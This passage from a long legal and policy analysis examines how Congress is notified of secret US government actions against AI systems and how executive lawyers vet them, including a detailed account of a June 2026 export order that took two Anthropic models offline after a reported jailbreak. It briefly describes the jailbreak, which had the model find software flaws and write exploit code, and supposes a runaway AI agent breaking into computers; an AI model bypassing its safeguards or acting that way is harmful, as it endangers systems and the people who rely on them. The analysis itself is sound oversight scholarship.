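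It is less clear whether the law covers an order with a foreign purpose. If the Commerce Department secretly told a cloud provider to cut off a Chinese customer, it would be trying to influence economic or military conditions abroad, and the public would not know of its role. Officials would almost certainly treat the order as regulation under an export control or sanctions statute. The covert action law has no exemption for regulation as such, though a lawyer might argue that its exemption for "administrative activities" applies.

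A finding cannot override federal law, so the president needs another law to compel an American company. That law also determines whether Congress is told.

### Notice under the other emergency laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after he declares a national emergency. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance." Whenever he uses the powers, he must immediately report the circumstances, his actions and his reasons, and he must report again at least every six months. These reports go to Congress as a whole, whereas notice of a covert action can be limited to eight members. But the president judges when consultation is possible, and a department acting under an existing emergency might not report a new order until the next six-month report. IEEPA also requires a threat that comes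 wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so it is poorly suited to a runaway model built in California.

Export controls require much less notice to Congress. The Commerce Department can send a company a nonpublic "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a license requirement. The department doesn't have to tell Congress about each letter. Committees can request the records, but they first have to know that a letter exists.

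The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritize government orders, and he has no general duty to notify Congress of each order. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. He made the threat in a private meeting, and the government could have followed it with a secret order without notifying the intelligence committees.

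Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the president to close communications facilities or have the government take them over. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes these as powers for wartime or a national emergency, but a national emergency is enough for radio stations and not for wire facilities, which might include internet exchanges. For those, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. It is doubtful that a cluster that trains models is a "facility or station for wire communication."

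The proclamation makes it hard to hide that the president has invoked section 706, though he could still try to hide which sites he closes. He has no duty to report the closures to Congress, but he must certify what the government owes owners for using or controlling their facilities so that Congress can pay them. Congress can end the wire powers early by concurrent resolution. Under a standing executive order, the director of the White House science office would exercise most of the section 706 powers once the president had made the required proclamation.

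The defense supply-chain law, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, has the strictest timing for notice. The Pentagon can use it to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems only after sending the defense committees a notice, which may be classified. The notice must summarize the risk and explain why less intrusive measures would not work. For intelligence systems, the notice also goes to the intelligence committees. A parallel law for intelligence agencies (published by GovInfo) also provides for notice to the intelligence committees.

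The Pentagon handled this duty badly when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media on February 27, 2026. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that a government lawyer later conceded that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked the required discussion of less intrusive measures. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* says the court thought the record suggested that officials had written all of it after the announcement. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation violated the statute and that the procedural errors were not harmless.

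The government has since fared better in a related case. ABC News (2026) reported that on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what can count as such a risk.

Anthropic could expose the faulty letters because it knew about the designation and sued. If Hegseth had used his power to withhold the basis for the exclusion, the statute would have barred bid protests against the exclusion. A constitutional claim might still have been possible, but the committees would have been a much more important check.

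Finally, the executive branch prepares draft orders called presidential emergency action documents in advance and does not publish them. No general statute requires the president to show the drafts to Congress. A draft cannot create a power, so a signed order would still need a legal basis, and any duty to notify Congress would depend on that basis. If the basis were the president's own constitutional authority, there might be no such duty.

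The table sets out the minimum notice for nine possible actions.

| Action | Law | Who has to hear about it | When | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA secretly sabotages a rival's cluster abroad | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | Yes |
| Military secretly attacks a foreign government's cluster online | 10 U.S.C. 394 and 395 | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards, if "sensitive" | No |
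| Military secretly attacks a private foreign cluster online | 10 U.S.C. 394 and 396 | Defense committees | Within 48 hours if it uses an approved cyber weapon; otherwise quarterly | No |
| NSA copies a foreign laboratory's weights to study them | 50 U.S.C. 3092 | Intelligence committees | In advance if significant, subject to "due regard" for secrecy | No |
| FBI seizes a domestic data center under a sealed warrant | Criminal procedure | A judge; no specific duty to tell Congress | Before the seizure | No |
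| Secret order to a cloud provider to cut off a foreign customer | IEEPA | Congress | Beforehand if possible, at once on use, then every six months | No |
| "Is informed" letter to a chip company | Export controls | The company | When the letter takes effect | No |
| Closure of an internet exchange | Section 706 | The public, through the proclamation | Before the closure | No |
| Exclusion of an AI company from military systems | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense committees, sometimes also intelligence committees | Before the exclusion | No |

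### How far the general reporting duty reaches at home

A defender of the present system could reply that the general reporting duty in sections 3091 and 3092 gives the intelligence committees a second source of information. As worded in the U.S. Code, section 3092 does not include the word "abroad," and it covers activities that anyone carries out on an agency's behalf. If the NSA secretly monitored an American laboratory's network for signs of a runaway model, it would have to keep both committees informed, and either committee could demand the legal basis for the monitoring.

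The internal directive on notifying Congress supports this reply. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, its examples of reportable matters include significant activities that the president or the National Security Council specifically directs, and activities that should have a major impact on national security interests. A secret intelligence operation against a leading American AI company would almost certainly fit one of those descriptions.

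The reply applies only to intelligence activities, though. A Commerce Department order to stop exporting chips is not one, and neither is a utility's decision to cut power at the government's request. Some departments have both intelligence offices and ordinary functions, so the FBI could present a seizure as a criminal investigation, and the Energy Department could handle a shutdown through its electricity officials.

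In an AI emergency, several agencies would probably act on the same information. If the NSA detected an AI agent and the Commerce Department ordered a shutdown, the intelligence committees would be entitled to hear about the detection, but they might learn of the shutdown only if the NSA included it in its report or someone asked.

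## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter that the Commerce Department had not announced or published. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. This is the closest real case to a secret emergency order against an American AI developer, although the secrecy lasted only an evening.

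### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

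*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

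At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat." Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and other executives argued with officials through the afternoon, and the models stayed up until the letter came. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not check its users' nationality, so complying meant a complete shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realizing this, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was indeed the goal.

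Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, judged the company's first fixes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

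David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's account on X the day after the shutdown. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get past Fable's guardrails. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

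Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It described the flaws the model found as minor and already known. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

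Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's findings.

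Anthropic has the stronger argument on the technical question, at least in public. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, while officials have mentioned their own tests without publishing results. Its claim that it was kept uninformed is weaker. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told the government, so Anthropic could probably guess what the 1 p.m. call was about. Neither side disputes that officials asked for a takedown and did not get one.

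### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. BIS usually changes these rules in public, but an "is informed" letter lets it skip the public comment period and immediately require one company to get a license for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Speed makes sense in those cases because a shipment could leave before BIS finished writing a public rule.

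A company that wants to resume the transaction has to apply for a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve the letter, so more departments can review a request for an exception than reviewed the restriction.

The letter to Anthropic was much broader than usual. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a license "until further notice" for any destination and any foreign person, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section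 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. A risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence might justify cutting off users who are in those countries or have links to them, but Lutnick used it to cut off people with no such links, such as a schoolteacher in Toronto.

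### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Fable users send prompts over the internet and receive text, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in late June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate such access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that authority.

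To apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States, the government needs the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This exclusion weakens one argument the government might make, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers.

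The government's better argument is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would support controlling dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off harmless ones as well, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not separate the two. The legal dispute therefore depends in part on the factual one about the jailbreak.

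Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." Bullock's view looks right for ordinary users. The government has a stronger legal case when it comes to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, but some of them were presumably needed to fix the model.

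No court had to decide the matter while the order was in force. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was nothing left for an injunction to stop.

### What Congress learned

Axios was the first to report the letter publicly, on Friday evening, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic released a statement later that night, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

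Nobody has reported that Commerce told any committee in advance, and the reactions of senior legislators suggest that it did not. On June 15, Ted Cruz, whose Senate Commerce Committee handles AI policy, knew only "what's been reported in the press," according to Politico's *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). The next day, Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that he had not been briefed on the reasoning (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*). Someone may have told the leaders of the intelligence committees in a classified setting. One of those leaders, Senator Mark Warner, publicly questioned the administration's motives.

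On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, who had tested the model, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the Export Control Reform Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. The four were working from "publicly available accounts" and had to ask the department to confirm which regulation it had used.

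The four members offered to hold a classified session and wanted an answer by June 26. Lutnick sent Anthropic his letter about trusted partners that day. If he answered the members, the reply does not appear to be public.

A Commerce official first faced detailed public questions about the order in mid-July, two weeks after the controls had ended, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the BIS budget. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's call. Kessler would not confirm that it had taken place, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessing models.

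### The order against the steps for a finding

According to the official who spoke to Axios, Lutnick was acting at Donald Trump's direction when he called Amodei on June 12. A covert action would have required Trump to put his decision in writing. The only known signature on this order is Lutnick's, and the evidence of Trump's role is the official's anonymous remark, made three weeks later.

Lutnick had to name a legal authority, much as a president does for a covert operation. He did not have to state a purpose, and officials gave reporters two different ones. Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could work on the first condition but had no control over the second. A president can also write a vague finding,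 but he would at least have had to settle on an objective before the models went offline.

It is not publicly known whether government lawyers reviewed the letter, or how closely. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* lists the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director, Kessler and several White House aides as taking part in that Friday's phone calls. None of them seems to have had the job of testing the case for acting.

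Notice to Congress is the only step with no equivalent. With advance notice, a legislator might have asked the administration on Friday afternoon whether other models had the same weakness. The four House members asked that question within a week, working from press reports, and the government's case looks weakest on that point.

The order was reconsidered sooner than a restricted covert action finding has to be. It had no end date, but pressure from Anthropic, which was losing business every day, ended it after 18 days. A president has 180 days before he must reconsider a restricted finding. Anthropic could also send engineers to Washington, which the target of a covert action abroad can't do.

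Reporters had the letter within hours, without any legal deadline forcing its disclosure. Anthropic was willing to talk about the order, and users would have noticed the outage anyway. Officials were not trying very hard to hide the order either, since one explained it to Axios the same night. The case therefore can't show how long a determined administration could keep such an order secret, or whether briefed legislators would have changed it.

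Two quieter episodes suggest that a smaller measure could stay hidden for longer. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, several weeks before the June order, the government asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos. Anthropic did so quickly, with no outage for the public to notice, and the press reported it later. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and announced the restriction itself. The government did not need to send an "is informed" letter in either case, so there was no order for Congress to ask for.

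## Getting legal approval inside the executive branch

Several groups of government lawyers normally review a covert action, whatever legal review the June order received. Section 3093 doesn't specify who must check that a finding is lawful, so the review follows executive branch custom.

### From agency lawyers to the Office of Legal Counsel

The agency that would carry out a covert action reviews the proposal first. Lawyers from other departments then review it with the legal adviser to the National Security Council, and the White House counsel advises the president. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, requires the council to send the president a recommendation on every proposed covert action, along with any dissents.

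If a legal question is new or the lawyers disagree, they can take it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office that advises the president and the agencies. The attorney general has delegated his authority to give legal opinions to OLC, and by long custom the agencies treat its answer as final. In October 2025, CNN reported that some Pentagon lawyers doubted the legality of the strikes on suspected drug boats but could not overrule OLC. An opinion stays in effect across administrations unless OLC withdraws it, so a 1986 opinion on delaying notice to Congress could still matter.

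Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) do not bind the president. In a court filing in May, the Department of Justice (2026) described an OLC memorandum as advice and argued that the office has no authority to make the president's decision for him. An OLC opinion can therefore settle the legal question for a military lawyer who objects, but the president can still ignore it.

Officials also want an OLC opinion because it helps protect them from prosecution. The Justice Department would have to bring any federal case, and it would struggle to convict people for doing what its own lawyers had called legal. When the department published several CIA interrogation memos in April 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute officers who had relied on them in good faith. OLC concluded in its drug boat opinion that the troops involved would not face prosecution, according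 to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

Companies get less protection. Telephone companies that helped with warrantless surveillance after 2001 faced dozens of lawsuits until Congress gave them immunity in 2008. If the government asked a cloud provider to disable a customer's servers, the provider would probably want more legal protection than a secret memo.

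Judges rarely decide whether an OLC opinion is right. The opinion is not an order to anyone, so a challenger has to show harm from the operation itself, which is difficult if the operation is secret. Even someone who knows about the operation may fail. In 2010 Nasser al-Awlaki sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen, and a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the killing would be lawful. When people sue to have an opinion released, the judge decides only whether the public may read it.

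### One lawyer and the surveillance program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to intercept some international communications, including those of people in the United States, without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily required. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the program in October on the same day he gained access to it. OLC did not issue its first opinion on the program until November 2.

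John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, drafted the legal opinion. Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about the program. Before Yoo left in May 2003, the only other people at the Justice Department who knew, apart from FBI staff, were Ashcroft and James Baker, the counsel for intelligence policy. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the press that Yoo had worked on the program. Ashcroft requested access for his deputy and his chief of staff but did not get it.

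Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention the section of FISA that lets the government act without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. OLC usually has other lawyers review its opinions, and a colleague who knew the field would probably have caught both omissions. Yoo also described some of the program's activities inaccurately, so his opinion did not cover everything the NSA was doing.

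The factual side of the review also lacked independence. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and before each renewal intelligence analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. CIA lawyers reviewed the draft and asked for more information if they did not find "a compelling case" for renewal. Intelligence staff called these assessments the "scary memos." OLC then relied on them to judge whether the surveillance was still reasonable.

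### The interrogation memos

On August 1, 2002, OLC issued two opinions on interrogation that Yoo had largely drafted and Bybee signed. In the first, they defined torture so narrowly that physical pain qualified only if it was the kind that accompanies organ failure or death. They also argued that Congress could not stop the president from ordering harsh interrogations in wartime. In the second, they approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, for the CIA to use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

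The first opinion leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over OLC in October 2003, withdrew it that month. The office published a replacement in December with a broader definition of torture, but said in a footnote that it would still reach the same conclusions as in its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees. In May 2005 it approved waterboarding again. President Barack Obama forbade officials to rely on these opinions in January 2009. Justice Department ethics investigators found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled them in 2010 and found only poor judgment.

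### The confrontation of March 2004

Goldsmith and another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, gained access to the surveillance program in 2003 and found the faults in Yoo's work. By early March 2004, Ashcroft and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed with them that parts of the program had no legal basis. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on March 4, leaving Comey in charge.

The current authorization ran out on March 11. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one. At a meeting on March 9 without the three Justice Department lawyers, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department's approval. FBI director Robert Mueller replied that he could have a problem with that.

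The next evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft told them about his legal concerns and pointed to Comey as the acting attorney general. Bush signed the renewal the following morning, with Gonzales certifying it in place of the attorney general. The renewal stated that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced FISA.

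Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all drafted letters threatening or announcing their resignations. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush on March 12. According to Comey, Bush did not seem to have heard the full extent of the department's objections. On March 17 Bush agreed to change or end the activities that the department could not defend.

Bush overruled the lawyers on the law before he gave way to them. On March 12 Goldsmith himself wrote that Bush had determined the program to be lawful and that this determination bound the whole executive branch, including Comey. Four days later Gonzales told Comey in a letter that the president had settled the question. Bush gave way the next day, presumably because he did not want to lose the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year.

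President Bush gave up little. The NSA kept intercepting international calls without warrants until early 2007, under a new OLC opinion that relied on Congress's 2001 authorization to use force against al-Qaeda. Documents declassified later show that the dispute centered on the bulk collection of data about Americans' internet use. That collection resumed in July 2004 with the approval of the secret surveillance court.

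### Al-Awlaki, the drug boats and Venezuela

OLC wrote two opinions in 2010 approving the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. David Barron, who then headed the office, signed the longer one on July 16. A federal statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad. Barron concluded that the statute did not cover a killing under lawful public authority, and that the 2001 authorization of force provided that authority. He also argued that al-Awlaki's right to due process did not rule out a strike if al-Awlaki posed a continued and imminent threat and capture was not feasible.

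Barron at least dealt with the most obvious statute in his way. The New York Times later reported that he and a colleague grew uneasy about their first opinion after reading a law blog that discussed the murder statute. An outsider with no access to the secret file was able to help improve the opinion only because the press had already revealed that al-Awlaki was a target. A drone killed al-Awlaki on September 30, 2011. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not read the opinions until February 2013, and an appeals court released a redacted version of the July opinion in June 2014. Two years later the same court let the government withhold 59 other documents about drone strikes, according to Justia's *ACLU v. US DOJ* (2016).

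The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued its opinion on the strikes against suspected drug boats on September 5, 2025, three days after the armed forces began the attacks, according to Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026). The administration had reportedly asked for an opinion in July, so OLC may have given oral advice earlier. According to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025), the lawyers reasoned that the military was aiming at the drugs, not the people on board. By the fall of 2026, the strikes had killed 234 people.

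Members of Congress have been able to read the boat strike opinion, and some have criticized its reasoning, but the public still has not seen it. The Pentagon's general counsel swore that only senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers had seen the Pentagon's copy. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *OLC Drug Cartel Memo FOIA* reports that on the same day in October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi would not confirm to one Senate committee that the opinion existed, while a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged it to another.

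The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and that center sued for the opinion. On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had treated it "as its effective law and policy," according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026). An agency may not keep secret the law it applies, so the government lost two of its grounds for withholding the opinion. It still claims the privilege that protects advice to the president. The judge ordered a list of everyone who had seen the opinion, because sharing it too widely could end that privilege, and the ACLU was still arguing the point in late November, according to *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026).

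The administration treated its Venezuela opinion differently. OLC finished it on December 23, 2025, for the legal adviser to the National Security Council. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, and the Justice Department released a redacted version of the opinion ten days later. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), OLC concluded that the raid would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense." On that view, the president did not need Congress's approval. Newsday reported that Republican leaders said they had received no advance notice.

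Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a hostile but close reading, points out that OLC never itself found the operation lawful. The lawyers wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that it fell short of war. When they asked what would happen if American forces suffered heavy losses or the raid set off unrest, officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either. The lawyers took this as a reason to think that no war would follow, which gives officials a reason not to plan for things going wrong. OLC did record the weaknesses in its evidence about Maduro, which is how critics know about them.

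The Venezuela opinion also depends on earlier opinions that the public cannot read. According to a transcription, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025) adopts the analysis of opinions from the campaign against drug cartels instead of repeating it.

| Opinion | Timing | How long before the public could read the reasoning |
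|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, November 2001 | After the program began | 7 years 8 months, in a summary by inspectors general |
| Interrogation, August 2002 | Before waterboarding began | 22 months for the first opinion, through a leak; 6 years 8 months for the second |
| Al-Awlaki, July 2010 | 14 months before his death | Almost 4 years, by court order |
| Drug boats, September 2025 | 3 days after the first strike | Still secret after 15 months |
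| Venezuela, December 2025 | 11 days before the raid | 3 weeks, by the administration's choice |

### Whether internal lawyers can stop a president

The 2004 confrontation over the surveillance program is the best evidence that executive branch lawyers can check secret presidential action, but it depended on conditions that would be missing in an AI emergency. The program needed a new signature every 45 days, and after about two and a half years the job of signing had passed to lawyers who doubted its legality. A president might need only one approval, given in a single night, to disable a data center, so lawyers who took over later would have no renewal to refuse.

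The other cases are weaker evidence that lawyers always approve than they appear. An operation usually goes ahead only if somebody has cleared it, so a list of famous operations will mostly be a list of approvals. When OLC objects, officials may drop or change the plan without the public ever hearing of it. Just Security similarly notes that OLC's war powers opinions record "the yesses and not the nos," so each new opinion can build on past approvals without having to address past refusals.

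People who have done this work are still skeptical of it. Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, calls OLC's opinions on the use of force "promiscuously permissive." Bob Bauer, who defended the legality of the 2011 Libya strikes as a White House lawyer, writes in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* that arguing from the executive branch's own precedents can be "a rigged game."

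The record shows that how many people read a legal opinion matters. Yoo's surveillance opinion stood while almost nobody could read it and failed soon after two more lawyers read it. Having a second and third lawyer with full access to the facts review an opinion would take only hours, so there would probably be time for it even in an emergency.

### What Congress can demand

Since 2010, the intelligence committees have had the right to demand the legal basis of a covert action, which can get them reasoning that the public could get only by suing. But the statute does not mention Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinions by name, so an agency could try to satisfy it with a letter that states the conclusion and cites a few laws. The Senate committee got the OLC opinions on killing Anwar al-Awlaki more than a year after his death, when Obama needed its members' votes to confirm John Brennan as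 CIA director.

Congress has even less to rely on when the action falls outside intelligence. When the Trump administration claimed in 2026 that its war with Iran had "terminated," Democratic senators had to write to the president for the OLC opinion behind the claim, according to Alaska Native News' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion Behind Trump Lie*. Congress would likewise have to ask for an opinion supporting a Commerce Department order against an AI company.

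The administration is also claiming privilege more broadly. It withheld its legal analysis of whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar (CBS News, *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*), even though the analysis was not a military secret. In August 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* that the privilege can cover confidential advice from people outside the government. If a technology executive privately warned the president about a competitor's model, Congress might not be able to find out what the executive said.

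### An opinion on disabling an American data center

Suppose an AI agent is running on rented servers in Ohio and the president wants the NSA to disable them secretly, without the operator's consent. Because the operation is domestic, he does not need a covert action finding, but he does need a law that allows it.

OLC would have to start with *Youngstown*. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. Neither section 706 nor IEEPA clearly covers disabling a private computing cluster in the United States, so OLC would have to explain why the limits in those laws do not weaken the president's claim to authority. It could also argue, as Yoo did about FISA, that the president may override those limits.

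Federal law also makes it a crime to damage a computer without authorization. The statute exempts "lawfully authorized" protective and intelligence activity by federal agencies, but the exemption applies only if some other law authorizes the operation. Since the NSA is part of the Defense Department, OLC might also have to consider the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law.

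The constitutional questions about property are more familiar. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to seize machines unless there is no time to get one. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property for public use, with exceptions for emergencies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe oil companies compensation for depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. The Office of Legal Counsel would also have to consider other tenants of the building, such as a hospital that stores its records there.

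Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model's output. The government could more easily defend a shutdown against a free speech challenge if it acted because the agent was breaking into computers than if it acted because officials objected to the model's answers or its developer's politics. An order forbidding the operator to talk about the shutdown would itself restrict speech and need a separate justification.

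Due process is the legal requirement that secrecy makes hardest to meet. An owner is normally entitled to notice and a hearing before the government deprives him of property, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The owner of a secretly sabotaged data center might think the cooling had failed and would not know to ask for a hearing. To rely on the emergency exception, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would have to specify when the government will tell the owner what it did.

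Once he knows, he can sue, and a judge does not have to follow OLC. Until then, a cleared legislator reading the opinion could look for the faults of the earlier ones:

- OLC finished it after the machines went down.
- It leaves out *Youngstown* or the limits that Congress wrote into the emergency laws.
- The lawyers write that the president "could" find a threat to life, without recording who assessed the threat or how.
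- They accept an assurance that other tenants will be fine, although nobody has planned for an outage.
- The main argument is in another secret opinion, which the legislator has not seen.
- It sets no limit on time, place or target, so officials could use it again for a different company.
- It describes a different operation from the one that the agency carried out.

The last fault may be the easiest for a legislator to find, because comparing the opinion with the agency's own account takes no legal training. It was also one of the main reasons Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey stopped relying on Yoo's work in 2004.

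## Writing the finding: narrow orders and standing licenses

The president could meet all the requirements of section 3093, from the foreign policy objective to the list of agencies, in a finding of three or four sentences. How much the finding restrains anyone afterwards depends mostly on what else he chooses to include.

### What the president can leave out

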